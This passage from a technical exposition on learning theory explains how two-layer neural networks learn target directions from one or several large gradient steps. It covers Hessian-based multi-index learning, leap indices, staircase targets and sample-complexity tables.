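An infinitely large penalty attains the upper value, because it suppresses everything in the features except μ₀(u), which is much larger than the other terms because all neurons share it. In either case the network chooses from at most two functions of u, and a typical target is not a combination of them. Changing the learning rate h changes κ and therefore the two functions. For erf neurons and an erf target, h ≈ 4.08 makes μ₀ equal to the target and the error can reach zero, which is the match Ba and colleagues found. With equal multipliers h has to be tuned to get this match, but with Gaussian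 multipliers some neurons in the layer already have the right value of κ.

### Variety in the second layer

If the second-layer weights start with k different values instead of one, the neurons form k groups with different spike strengths, and the network can combine up to 2k functions of u. With erf neurons, a single group gives μ₀(u) = erf(κu/√3), which always rises or always falls. With two groups, the network can combine two such curves with different slopes, and the result can rise, fall and rise again.

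Dandi and colleagues measured the effect for ReLU neurons and a tanh target with N = 2,048 and N = 1.5d. They compared k = 1 (all multipliers equal 1), k = 2 (a tenth of them equal −1) and a case with four values. The test error dropped substantially as soon as k exceeded 1. The error is higher at k = 1 because, when every neuron has the same positive shift, the smoothed ReLU μ₀ is flat on the left and keeps rising on the right, while tanh levels off on both sides. Neurons with a negative multiplier add the mirror image.

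Neither Cui and colleagues nor Dandi and colleagues give exact formulas for Gaussian second-layer weights, which take infinitely many values. Only the upper bound of Ba and colleagues applies in that case.

### What happens to the spectrum of the features

Below this rate, the bulk stays unchanged and only the number of spikes grows with α, so it was unclear how the bulk and spikes would combine at α = ½. Dandi and colleagues computed the limit for the matrix ΦᵀΦ/N, where Φ is the n by N matrix of trained features.

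Each of the k groups of neurons has an average output μ₀ that varies with u by an amount of order 1. Each average adds a rank-one matrix with a squared operator norm of order nN, so after division by N there are k eigenvalues of order d, far outside the bulk. The step also changes the shape of the bulk. In their example, with ReLU neurons, a sine target and n = 0.8d, the bulk becomes wider and its tail longer. They suggest that some of the many spikes merge into the bulk as α reaches ½.

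The bulk should change because the step gives the rows of Φ very different sizes. For a ReLU neuron with a random input z of variance 1, the variance of the output is 0.34 before the step. After the step, an input with κu = 2 activates 98 per cent of the neurons, and the variance of their outputs rises to 0.96. An input with κu = −2 activates only 2 per cent, and the variance falls to 0.006. The bulk is therefore that of a mixture instead of a single random matrix. Experimenters had already seen longer tails in trained networks, often together with lower test errors, and Dandi and colleagues prove the effect for this setting.

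Their method replaces the random matrix (ΦᵀΦ/N − zI)⁻¹, which gives the eigenvalues of ΦᵀΦ/N, with a non-random one. They average first over the data with u held fixed, then over the initial weights. The replacement depends on each neuron only through its multiplier and its initial overlap with β⋆. The same matrix, enlarged by adding the labels as an extra feature, also gives the test error. This proves the formulas of Cui and colleagues when n₀ is at least d¹⁺ᵋ. The proof assumes an odd activation, finitely many second-layer values, and a bounded Lipschitz link with mean zero and a linear part, so it does not cover the ReLU examples.

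### What one direction buys

The results so far concern single-index targets, while *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* also studies targets that depend on several directions. With a batch of order d, one step learns only one of these directions, that of the target's linear part. With larger batches, one step can learn more of them.

Conditional Gaussian equivalence shows what the network can do with this one direction. For fixed u, a prediction is linear in the rest of x, but its intercept and its slopes can depend on u. The network can therefore learn any part of the target that is linear in the other directions once u is known, and nothing else. (The result is a lower bound on the error. How close the network comes depends on the activation, the second layer and the amount of data.)

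The targets z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₂z₃, where zₖ is the k-th coordinate of the input, show which product terms the network can fit after one step. Both targets have variance 2, with a linear part z₁ and a product term with mean square 1. Random features learn at best the linear part and leave an error of 1. In both cases, one step adds the direction of z₁ to the weights. For a fixed z₁, the term z₁z₂ is linear in z₂ with slope z₁, so the network can fit it even though no neuron has moved towards z₂. The network still cannot fit z₂z₃, because that term remains quadratic when z₁ is fixed.

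For a ReLU neuron, the average slope of the output in directions other than u is the probability that the neuron is active, P(z + κⱼu > 0), which rises with u if κⱼ is positive and falls if κⱼ is negative. Each neuron also has a small random overlap with the direction of z₂. If neuron j's second-layer weight is proportional to that overlap times the sign of κⱼ, the neurons' contributions to the slope in z₂ add up to a function of u that is negative for negative u and positive for positive u, which is roughly what z₁z₂ requires. This construction fails with an odd activation, because the network's output then changes sign when x does and z₁z₂ does not.

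The overlaps with z₂ are only about 1/√d, so adding them up takes a number of neurons proportional to d. With a bounded number of neurons, the best the network can do after one step is predict the average of the target given z₁. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂, that average is z₁, which leaves an error of 1, the same as for random features.

The simulations for the two targets used d = 256, batches of 4d, 8d and 16d, and a range of widths. The step lowered the test error far below that of random features for z₁ + z₁z₂ but brought no improvement for z₁ + z₂z₃.

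The batch size matters here because β̂ is only partly aligned with z₁, with squared cosine ρ² = 1/(1 + 2d/n). The network cannot fit the product of z₂ and the part of z₁ that lies outside β̂, so the lowest possible error for the first target is 1 − ρ².

| Batch size | ρ² | Lowest error, z₁ + z₁z₂ | Lowest error, z₁ + z₂z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4d = 1,024 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 8d = 2,048 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
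| 16d = 4,096 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1 |

The more complicated target z₁ + H₃(z₁)z₂ + H₂(z₁)H₂(z₃) splits in the same way. Its nonlinear terms have mean squares 6 and 4. When the batch, the width and the regression sample are all proportional to d, the network can learn the first of these terms, although it has degree four, because it is linear in z₂ for fixed z₁. It cannot learn the second, which is quadratic in z₃. The paper conjectures that a regression with width and sample size of order d² would also learn the second term, since random features at that scale can fit quadratic functions of the directions that the first layer has not found.

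## One step on a much larger batch: several directions at once

The gradient also contains information about directions other than that of the target's linear part, but in smaller terms that sampling noise hides when the batch size is of order d. A batch size of order d² makes the largest of these terms visible above the noise, and a single step can then add several directions to W.

### The gradient of one neuron, term by term

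Row j of G is aⱼ times an average over the batch. As n grows, this average approaches

E[f⋆(x) σ′(⟨w, x⟩) x],

where w is the neuron's random start, here with length exactly 1. For Gaussian x, integration by parts turns the average of x times a function into the average gradient of that function. For the product of f⋆ and σ′ this gives

E[σ′(⟨w, x⟩) ∇f⋆(x)] + E[σ″(⟨w, x⟩) f⋆(x)] · w.

The part with σ″ points along the neuron's own start, so it says nothing about the target's directions. In the other part, expand the slope as σ′(t) = c₁ + 2c₂H₁(t) + 3c₃H₂(t) + … and integrate by parts again, once for each degree. Every degree adds one more derivative of f⋆ and one more factor of w:

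c₁D₁ + 2c₂D₂w + 3c₃D₃(w, w) + …

Here D₁ is the average gradient of the target and D₂ is its average Hessian, the d by d matrix of second derivatives. D₃ is the array of average third derivatives, and applying it to two copies of w gives a vector.

The linear term c₁D₁ does not contain w, so every neuron receives the same vector. This is the rank-one part from the earlier sections, without its sampling noise. The Hessian term 2c₂D₂w differs from neuron to neuron. If the target depends on r directions, D₂ maps every vector into their span, so the Hessian terms of all the neurons form a matrix of rank at most r. Statisticians call the leading eigenvectors of D₂ the principal Hessian directions, and *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) uses this name for what the first gradient reveals.

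The target z₁z₂, the product of the first two coordinates, has a gradient that averages to zero and a Hessian with a 1 in positions (1, 2) and (2, 1) and zeros elsewhere. A neuron that starts with coordinates (w₁, w₂) in this plane therefore moves along (w₂, w₁). Different neurons move along different lines, which together cover the plane.

### Signal against noise

A random unit vector w has a component of about 1/√d along any fixed direction, so each factor of w divides the size of a term by about √d. Every input has length about √d, so an average over n samples differs from its expected value by about √(d/n). This sampling noise is the same for all the terms, and a term stands out when it is larger than the noise.

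| Term | Typical size | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| c₁D₁ | 1 | d |
| 2c₂D₂w | 1/√d | d² |
| 3c₃D₃(w, w) | 1/d | d³ |
| degree ℓ | 1/√d to the power ℓ − 1 | dˡ |

The activation must have a non-zero Hermite coefficient of the same degree, so the Hessian does not affect the step with tanh, and the cubic term does not affect it with ReLU.

For ReLU neurons and the target z₁z₂, the squared length is about 1/(πd) for the expected move and d/(2n) for the noise. With d = 1,000, a typical neuron's move divides between the two as follows.

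| Samples n | Share of the squared move inside the target plane | Cosine with the plane |
|---|---|---|
| 31,600 | 2% | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 39% | 0.62 |
| 10,000,000 | 86% | 0.93 |

### An algorithm built around the Hessian

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, turned the Hessian term into a learning guarantee. Their network is a ReLU network with a bias bⱼ added to each neuron's input, and the biases start at zero. The algorithm has five steps:

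1. Compute the mean label α and the label-correlation vector β̂, and replace each label yᵢ by yᵢ − α − ⟨β̂, xᵢ⟩.
2. Take one gradient step on W, with a weight decay of 1/η.
3. Draw new biases from a standard Gaussian.
4. Train the second layer by gradient descent with weight decay, on the same data.
5. Add α + ⟨β̂, x⟩ back to the network's output.

The subtraction in step 1 removes the linear term, which is √d times as large as the Hessian term. For the target z₁ + z₂z₃ with d = 1,000, a step without the subtraction moves a typical neuron about 28 times as far along z₁ as within the plane of z₂ and z₃. Neither more data nor a larger learning rate changes this ratio.

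Subtracting ⟨β̂, x⟩ helps even when the target has no linear part. In that case β̂ is pure noise, and without the subtraction every neuron would receive the same noise vector c₁β̂. For ReLU this common vector accounts for half of the noise's squared length. In the example above, removing it raises the share inside the plane at n = d² from 39 to 56 per cent.

The weight decay in step 2 cancels W₀ exactly, so row j of the new W is a multiple of D₂wⱼ plus noise. If W₀ stayed, every neuron would keep a random component spread over all d directions. The learning rate also has to be larger, about √(Nd) up to logarithms in the scaling used here, which is √d times the largest useful rate of the last section. That limit assumed a gradient with a linear part. Without the linear part, the gradient is √d times smaller, so a rate of √(Nd) moves a neuron by about its own length.

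The new biases in step 3 matter because a ReLU without a bias always bends at zero. Neurons that bend at different points can combine into any smooth curve. Damian and colleagues prove that a weighted average over the biases reproduces every power uᵏ for u between −1 and 1.

The network's initial output was small enough to ignore in the earlier sections, but it adds a vector of length about 1/√N to the gradient of every neuron. When N is proportional to d, that vector is as long as the Hessian term. Damian and colleagues avoid this problem by starting the neurons in pairs with equal wⱼ and opposite aⱼ, so that the initial output is exactly zero.

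After the subtraction, the singular values of G for z₁z₂ form a bulk with two spikes. With d = 1,000, N = 2,000 and n = d², the spikes are near 0.013 and the largest noise singular value is only about 0.001. In Frobenius norm the noise is nearly as large as the signal, 0.016 against 0.018, because it is spread over a thousand directions. In general, G has one spike of size 2c₂|λ|/√d for each non-zero eigenvalue λ of D₂. These spikes separate from the noise once n is a large enough multiple of d, a much smaller batch than individual neurons need to align with the target.

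### What the algorithm learns

Damian and colleagues assume that the target is a polynomial of degree p in r directions and that D₂ has rank r. The second condition is necessary because the rows of the new W contain only directions in the range of D₂. The target z₁z₂ satisfies this condition, but z₁² + H₃(z₂) does not, because its average Hessian has only one non-zero entry, for z₁.

Under these assumptions, their Theorem 1 bounds the average absolute error on new data. The bound, in excess of the label noise, tends to zero once n is much larger than

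d²r + d·rᵖ

and the width is much larger than rᵖ, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on how unequal the eigenvalues of D₂ are. A kernel method needs about dᵖ samples. For d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, the two counts are about two million and 10¹².

The d²r term in the sample count comes from finding the directions, and the drᵖ term comes from fitting a polynomial in r variables. The degree p therefore affects the count only through rᵖ, which is 16 in this example. The factor d in front of rᵖ appears because both layers are trained on the same data. With new data for the second layer, the count falls to d²r + rᵖ.

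The trained first layer is also useful for other tasks. In Theorem 3 of Damian and colleagues, W stays fixed after pretraining on about d²r samples, and only the second layer is retrained on a new target. Learning any polynomial of degree p in the same r directions then takes only about rᵖ new samples, regardless of d. This includes targets such as H₃(⟨x, u⟩), whose average gradient and Hessian are zero, so a first step trained directly on them would find no signal at n of order d².

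### The experiments with d = 10

Damian and colleagues tested the sample count on the target H₂/2 + H₄/(4√3), a function of one projection ⟨x, u⟩. The target's quadratic and quartic parts each contribute half of its variance. They used d = 10, label noise of variance 1 and networks with 100 and 1,000 neurons. They chose the weight decay on 100,000 held-out samples, measured the error on another 100,000 and repeated every run with ten random seeds.

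The random features model and the neural tangent kernel learned only the quadratic part and stopped at an error of ½. The network trained with the algorithm went from an error of 1 to nearly zero excess error without stopping at ½, even with 100 neurons. We would expect this sudden drop if the quadratic part reveals u and the second layer then fits the whole curve along u.

In the transfer experiment, the new target was H₃(⟨x, u⟩)/√6. After pretraining on 1 or 10 samples, the network needed about d³ = 1,000 new samples to do better than a constant prediction. After pretraining on at least d² = 100 samples, it needed only a few new samples to begin learning, and the error then fell quickly.

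Both experiments clearly show the qualitative gap, but they do not test the exponents. Successive powers of d differ by only a factor of ten when d = 10, so a moderate constant factor could be mistaken for a power of d.

### When the Hessian is zero

Theorem 2 of Damian and colleagues shows that the rank condition on D₂ is more than a convenience. The theorem applies to learners that have no access to individual samples and can only query averages of the form E[y·h(x)], each returned with an error of up to τ. Gradient descent on the squared error is such a learner because each coordinate of the gradient is one of these averages plus a term that does not depend on the labels.

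The proof uses the targets Hₚ(⟨x, u⟩)/√p! for a very large set of nearly perpendicular directions u. The average product of two such targets is ⟨u, v⟩ᵖ, which is of order d^(−p/2) up to logarithms. Because the targets are almost uncorrelated, an opponent can answer each of the learner's questions with zero, and each answer rules out only a few of the targets. The learner therefore needs answers with an error below about d^(−p/4) to make progress. An average over n samples has an error of about 1/√n, so n must be at least about d^(p/2).

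Damian and colleagues call this conversion a heuristic, because sampling errors are random rather than chosen by an opponent. For p = 2, the bound excludes only sample sizes below d, so it doesn't settle whether their algorithm needs d² samples.

### Matching bounds for a single step

*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* answers this question for a single step and for every degree. Its rule uses the leap index, the smallest ℓ for which Dₗ is not zero. This index extends the information exponent to several directions.

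Theorem 1 of the paper proves the negative half of the result. If n is of order d^(ℓ − δ) for some δ > 0, then after one step the squared cosine between any neuron and the target's subspace is at most about d^(−δ/2) for δ up to 1, ignoring logarithms, so it tends to zero. Comparing signal and noise as above suggests the faster rate d^(−δ), so the theorem's bound is probably not tight, but it still places the threshold at d^ℓ.

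Theorem 2 covers n of order dˡ or more. The learning rate in the present scaling is √N · d^((ℓ − 1)/2), which equals √N for ℓ = 1 and √(Nd) for ℓ = 2. If the activation has a non-zero Hermite coefficient at degree ℓ, the squared cosine of each neuron with the target's subspace is at least a random number with positive mean whose distribution does not depend on d. The neurons' components in that subspace span the directions that appear in Dₗ, up to an error of about 1/√d.

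One step thus learns only the directions of the lowest term, however large the batch is. If ℓ = 1, the only such direction is D₁.

| Target | Batch of order d | Batch of order d² | Batch of order d³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂z₃ | z₁ | z₁ | z₁ |
| z₁z₂ | nothing | z₁ and z₂ | z₁ and z₂ |
| z₁² + H₃(z₂) | nothing | z₁ | z₁ |
| H₃(z₁) + H₃(z₂) | nothing | nothing | z₁ and z₂ |

Reaching a higher term requires subtracting the lower terms from the labels, as in step 1 of the algorithm above, and using a larger batch. To find z₂ in z₁² + H₃(z₂), for example, one has to estimate the quadratic part, subtract it from the labels and take the step with about d³ samples.

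### Simulations with 40 neurons

The same paper tests the rule on targets of the form g(z₁) + g(z₂), where g is a Hermite polynomial of degree 1 to 4 and the 40 neurons use g as their activation. These polynomials have unbounded slopes, which the proofs exclude. One experiment uses d = 512 and n = 2¹⁸ = d², and the other uses d = 128 and n = 2²¹ = d³. The plots show the cosines of each neuron's gradient with the two target directions, next to a circle of radius 2/√d that marks the overlap of a random vector.

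For degree 2, the neurons spread over the plane in both experiments. The signal and noise estimates predict a cosine with the plane of about 0.8 at n = d². For degree 3, the neurons spread only at n = d³, where the expected move of a neuron is proportional to (w₁², w₂²), so each neuron turns mostly towards the axis it was already closer to. For degree 1, all the gradients lie on the diagonal, but this is a weak test because z₁ + z₂ depends on only one direction.

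Degree 4 should show no spread at n = d³, but the plot has a small one. The paper attributes this to the small value of d, and the constants support that explanation. Averaged over random starts, the squared signal is about 60/d times the squared noise, which is still almost one half at d = 128.

A further experiment measures the test error. The target is again g(z₁) + g(z₂), now with g = H₁ + H₂/2 + H₄/24, and the network has 1,024 ReLU neurons with d = 512. After one plain step, the network beats the best linear predictor once n is much larger than d, but the error then plateaus even when n reaches d², as the rule predicts for ℓ = 1. Subtracting the estimated linear part brings the error down to a lower plateau near n = d², below the error of a quadratic kernel. With n of order d, subtraction makes the results worse because the estimate is too noisy. In runs with 128 to 1,024 neurons, only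 the widest network beat the quadratic kernel.

### One giant step against many small ones

For ℓ = 1, a single step needs about as many samples as training with one new sample per step. For larger ℓ, a single step needs dˡ samples, which is d times the count Ben Arous and colleagues give for training one sample at a time, or nearly d times when ℓ = 2.

The two methods differ because, for ℓ above 1, the pull towards β⋆ grows with the neuron's overlap with β⋆. In sequential training, each small gain in overlap therefore strengthens the pull from all later samples. A single step evaluates every sample's gradient at the random start, where the pull is weakest.

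The single step saves time because its gradient is an average of n independent terms, which many machines can compute at once and then combine. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* gives the resulting running time as about d + log n operations. For ℓ = 2 and d = 1,000, sequential training takes d log d ≈ 6,900 steps of about 1,000 operations each, or about seven million operations one after another. With a million machines, the single step takes the time of about a thousand operations, though its total work is about 150 times that of sequential training.

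In *Online Learning and Information Exponents*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) studied batches of every size for one neuron and one target direction, with new data at each step. Up to a batch size of d^(ℓ/2), larger batches reduce the number of steps proportionally, so the total number of samples stays the same. Beyond that size, larger batches no longer reduce the number of steps, so the additional samples are wasted.

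The obstacle is the network's own output, which enters the squared error and adds a gradient term that pushes the neuron along its current weights. When the learning rate grows with d, this term acts like a large, erratic weight decay. Arnaboldi and colleagues remove most of it by training on the correlation between outputs and labels instead. The batch size can then grow to nearly d^(ℓ−1), and the number of steps falls to a power of log d.

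For ℓ = 3 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, the four procedures compare as follows.

| Procedure | Samples per step | Steps | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample at a time | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Squared error, best batch | 32,000 | 32 | 1,000,000 |
| Correlation loss, largest batch | 1,000,000 | a few | 1,000,000 |
| One giant step | 1,000,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

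Going from "a few" steps to one multiplies the data by a thousand. The counts in the table cover only weak recovery, and the correlation loss is a poor choice for the rest of training. In simulations by Arnaboldi and colleagues with a degree-3 target, the network escaped the initial plateau sooner with this loss, but the loss cannot lead it to the best fit. They therefore suggest switching to the squared error after the escape.

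### Repeating the step on the same batch

The factor d² for targets with a useful Hessian also applies only to a single step. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that about d^(1 + 1/T) samples can be enough with T steps on the first layer, all using one batch. This gives the d² of Damian and colleagues for T = 1 and d^1.5 for T = 2.

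They start the neurons very close to zero and use an activation that is nearly quadratic there, so that σ′(⟨w, x⟩) is close to ⟨w, x⟩. Each step, with suitable weight decay, then multiplies every neuron by the same d by d matrix,

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where ℓᵢ is the slope of the loss at an output of zero. For the squared error ℓᵢ is the label, up to a constant factor. M is an estimate of a matrix of rank r whose eigenvectors span the target's directions, with an error of about √(d/n) in operator norm.

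Even when n is only a large multiple of d, the leading eigenvectors of M therefore point towards the target, as the spikes of G do. But a random neuron starts with only 1/√d of its length along them. After one multiplication, the signal is about 1/√d and the noise is √(d/n), so n must again be about d². After T multiplications, the noise is (d/n)^(T/2). The signal is still about 1/√d if the r eigenvalues are equal, so n must be about d^(1 + 1/T).

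Too many steps cause a different failure. If the largest eigenvalue is κ times the smallest, the weakest direction loses a factor κ relative to the strongest at every step, and eventually all neurons point along the strongest one. The full requirement of Zhang and colleagues is

n ≥ C · (d · log d · T² · κ^(2T) + κ² · d^(1 + 1/T))

for some constant C. The best T grows like √(log d / log κ). For κ = 2 that is 4 steps at d = 1,000 and 5 steps at d = 1,000,000.

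With this choice the exponent of d tends to 1, the lowest possible value, but very slowly. For κ = 2 the guarantee still requires about d^1.63 samples at d = 1,000 and d^1.45 at d = 1,000,000, before constants and logarithms. In simulations with only four quadratic neurons and the target z₁² + z₂²/2, scaled to unit size, the required exponent fell towards 1 as d increased. Zhang and colleagues trained these networks with Adam for up to 1,000 passes over the data, so the runs support the theorem's conclusion more than its specific algorithm.

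The number of samples needed also depends on the loss function. For H₄(z₁) + H₄(z₂), a single step on the squared error needs d⁴ samples under the rule above. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so its gradient clips large labels. The clipped labels have a non-zero average Hessian although the original labels do not, and Zhang and colleagues show that their sample count then applies to this target too. The dˡ rule therefore applies specifically to the squared error, whose gradient uses the labels unchanged.

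## Several steps on fresh data: learning directions in sequence

A single step needs a batch of order d² to move the neurons along several directions. With batches of order d, a network can still learn several directions over several steps if each step uses new samples. The second step uses the same amount of data as the first, but it starts from weights that already respond to one direction of the target.

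### Why a second step can find what the first missed

Take the target z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂². Its average gradient is the vector (1, 1) in the plane of the first two coordinates, so the first step moves every neuron along the diagonal. It helps to use the diagonal as an axis:

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are again independent standard Gaussians. Since z₁² − z₂² = (z₁ + z₂)(z₁ − z₂), the target becomes

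√2·u + 2uv.

The first step learns u but not v. The label rises with v when u is positive and falls with v when u is negative, so the contributions along v from the two halves of the data cancel in the average of yx.

After the first step, the two halves no longer count equally. Suppose a step at the largest useful rate has given a ReLU neuron a component κ = 1 along u, next to a random part of length 1. The neuron is then active for three quarters of the inputs with u > 0 and for one quarter of those with u < 0. Its gradient averages over active inputs only, so the rise with v outweighs the fall. The component of the second gradient along v is

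aⱼ · 2E[u σ′(κu + z)] = aⱼ · (2/√(2π)) · κ/√(κ² + 1),

where z is the contribution of the random part. For κ = 1 this is 0.56aⱼ. At the random start κ is only about 0.03 for d = 1,000, and the formula gives 0.025aⱼ, which is the Hessian term of the last section. With 4d samples, the noise in the same row has a length of about 0.87|aⱼ| in both steps. The signal along v therefore grows from 3 per cent of the noise to 65 per cent.

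Since κ has the same sign as aⱼ, all neurons shift the same way along v, although half of them move backwards along u. For small aⱼ, the shift along u is proportional to aⱼ and the shift along v to aⱼ², so the neurons end up along a curve in the plane rather than a line.

After a step of this size the network's output is no longer negligible, so the second gradient depends on the residuals instead of the labels. The argument still holds because the output depends on the input only through the neurons' weights, which hardly overlap with v. The output therefore adds almost nothing to the gradient along v.

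Whether the network learns v depends on the activation. An odd activation such as tanh has an even derivative, so E[u σ′(κu + z)] is zero. A tanh network therefore gives the two halves of the data equal weight and does not learn v at the second step or at any fixed later step.

### The nested subspaces

Theorem 3 of *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* turns this mechanism into a rule for any fixed number of steps. It builds a growing sequence of subspaces U₀, U₁, U₂, … inside the span of the target's directions, starting with U₀ = {0}. To get from Uₜ to the next one, fix the input's projection on Uₜ at some value x and treat the target as a function of the remaining directions. Let D(x) be the average gradient of that function. Then

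Uₜ₊₁ = Uₜ ⊕ span{D(x) : x in Uₜ}.

At t = 0 nothing is fixed, so D is the average gradient D₁ of the whole target, and U₁ is the direction learned in one step.

By the theorem, after t steps, each on a new batch of order d samples, every neuron's overlap with any unit vector in Uₜ exceeds, with high probability, a positive random number that does not depend on d, up to an error of about 1/√d. The neuron's overlap with the target's other directions is at most about 1/√d, ignoring logarithms, which is no better than at the random start.

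The theorem requires the number of neurons and the learning rate to stay fixed as n and d grow, so it does not cover the proportional limit. It also requires the activation and the target to be polynomials, with the activation's degree at least as high as the target's. The proof shows that each overlap is close to a polynomial in the second-layer weights. A polynomial that is not identically zero vanishes only on a set of probability zero, so random second-layer weights almost surely give a non-zero overlap, and a direction once learned is not lost. The degree condition still allows odd polynomials such as t³, for which the calculation above gives zero, so the theorem is safest to apply to activations with both even and odd terms.

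For the target √2·u + 2uv, fixing u at λ leaves a linear function of v with slope 2λ. U₂ is therefore the whole plane, and the first layer learns the v direction at the second step.

Now change one sign and take z₁ + z₂ + z₁² + z₂². The sum z₁² + z₂² is a squared length, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so the target becomes

√2·u + u² + v².

With u fixed, the second target reduces to v² plus a constant. This has no linear part in v for any value of u, so U₂ equals U₁ and later steps add no new directions. The rotated coordinates show that the linear terms in both targets supply only the direction u, and that finding v requires a linear part in v once u is fixed, which the second target lacks. This is harder to see in the original coordinates, where z₁ and z₂ both appear as linear terms.

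The same failure affects every target of the form g(z₁) + g(z₂). Swapping z₁ and z₂ leaves the target unchanged but turns v into −v, so the target is an even function of v for every u.

### Staircases

The idea that learning the easy parts of a target can help a network learn the harder ones comes from work on inputs with coordinates +1 and −1. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) compared the product x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ with the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + …, which ends in the same product. They trained a five-layer ReLU network on 30 input coordinates. It learned the sum almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of degree, but failed to learn the product alone. A target has the staircase property if every product in it contains another of its products with exactly one factor fewer. Their proof that such targets are learnable applies to an unusual deep network with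 sparse random connections, trained one neuron at a time.

For two-layer networks under the mean-field scaling, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, found a weaker condition. The products in the target must have an order in which each adds at most one new coordinate. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ meets this condition, but z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ does not, because its second product adds both z₂ and z₃. The gradient on the z₂ weight is proportional to the z₃ weight and vice versa, and in the limit both weights start at zero, so neither grows. The condition is necessary for learning with order d new samples, and it is sufficient except for a set of coefficients of measure zero.

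One of the exceptions is z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄. For Gaussian inputs, a change of basis again shows why. Let u and v be the sum and difference of z₁ and z₂, divided by √2, and define s and t the same way from z₃ and z₄. Then z₁z₃ + z₂z₄ = us + vt. The first step finds u and the second finds s, but vt has no linear part when u and s are fixed. If the last coefficient is 2 instead of 1, the nested subspaces reach all four directions in four steps.

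Targets that miss the condition can still be learned, but more slowly. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, define the leap complexity L as the largest number of new coordinates that training must learn at once, in the most favourable order. For Gaussian inputs, each new coordinate is weighted by its Hermite degree. The target z₁ + z₂z₃ has information exponent 1 but leap complexity 2. They conjecture that training with one new sample per step takes about d steps for L up to 2 and dᴸ⁻¹ steps for larger L, ignoring logarithms. They proved a version of this for a class of Gaussian targets, with projections added to the gradient steps. In a simulation with d = 100 and 300 neurons, the target was z₁ plus three products, of the first 5, 9 and 14 coordinates. The error fell in four drops separated by plateaus, and the waits before the drops were roughly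 d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps.

This definition depends on the coordinate system. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₁² + z₂² has leap complexity 1 as written and 2 in terms of u and v. The conjecture excludes such cases, which form a set of measure zero. Its authors expect that a rotation-invariant definition would make the exclusion unnecessary for Gaussian inputs. The nested subspaces of Theorem 3 do not depend on the coordinates.

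Large batches reduce the number of steps. The gradient from one sample has only a vanishing component along a new direction, so one-sample training needs a number of steps that grows with d to accumulate it. Averaging over a batch of order d makes that component a fixed fraction of the gradient, so one step is enough. A staircase target then takes a constant number of steps instead of about d, while the total number of samples is of order d in both cases. With d = 1,000 and batches of 4d, a target with three stairs takes three steps and 12,000 samples. The 2022 paper already allowed a constant number of large batches for inputs of +1 and −1, and Theorem 3 extends this to Gaussian inputs and to directions that are not coordinate axes.

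### The experiments

*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* tests the contrast with ReLU networks of 256 neurons at d = 512. The first target is g(z₁) + g(z₂) with g = H₁ + H₂/2 + H₄/24, which is even in v. The second is z₁ − z₁² + z₂ + z₂², or √2·u − 2uv, the first worked example with its coordinates exchanged. Each of six training rounds takes a gradient step on new data and then refits the second layer by ridge regression. Repeating the rounds clearly lowered the test error for the second target. It helped little for the first, where the error stayed near the level that a single direction allows.

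Plots of each neuron's gradient at n = 4d show the cause. In the first step, the gradients for both targets lie along the diagonal. In the second step, the gradients for the symmetric target still lie along the diagonal, while those for the other target turn away from it towards the orientations that the theory predicts. Each plotted gradient is projected onto the target plane and then scaled to length 1, so the plots show its orientation in the plane but not how much of it lies there.

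Theorem 3 rules out finding v in the symmetric case only when the number of steps is fixed. A term such as v² moves a neuron along v in proportion to its existing overlap with v, so each step can multiply the overlap by a constant. Starting from 1/√d, the overlap could reach order 1 after about log d steps. For single-index targets, the paper's educated guess is log d steps when the information exponent is 2 and dˡ⁻² steps when the exponent ℓ is above 2. At d = 512, an overlap that doubled at every step would grow from 0.044 to 0.7 in only four steps. In a separate run to test for such a drift, with n = d = 8,192, 100 neurons and the target erf(z₁) + erf(z₂), the gradients kept nearly the same orientation for all six steps.

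### How the rank grows and where it stops

The number of target directions in the first layer after t steps is the dimension of Uₜ:

| Target | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁z₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z₁ + z₂z₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₁² + z₂² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂² | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| z₁/3 + 2z₁z₂/3 + z₂z₃ | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| z₁/3 + 2H₂(z₁)z₂ + z₁z₃ | 1 | 3 | 3 |

For the last target, the network learns two directions in one step. With z₁ fixed, the target's slopes in z₂ and z₃ are 2H₂(z₁) and z₁, and as z₁ varies, this pair traces a curve that does not lie on a line through the origin. In simulations with ReLU networks at n = 4d, the directions for the last two rows appeared in the predicted order.

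If a step adds no direction, all later steps start from the same subspace and add none either. Every step before that adds at least one, so for a target with r directions, the number of learned directions reaches its final value within r steps.

For networks whose width is proportional to d, there is a matching result for two steps. Moniri and Hassani let the learning rates grow as N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents below ½. As before, the first step shifts the input to neuron j by c₁η₁aⱼp, with p = ⟨β̂, x⟩. Expanding the neuron's average slope in powers of this shift gives a second gradient of

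Σₖ (k + 1)cₖ₊₁(c₁η₁)ᵏ · aᵏ⁺¹ β̂₂,ₖᵀ, where β̂₂,ₖ is the average of y·pᵏ·x over the second batch

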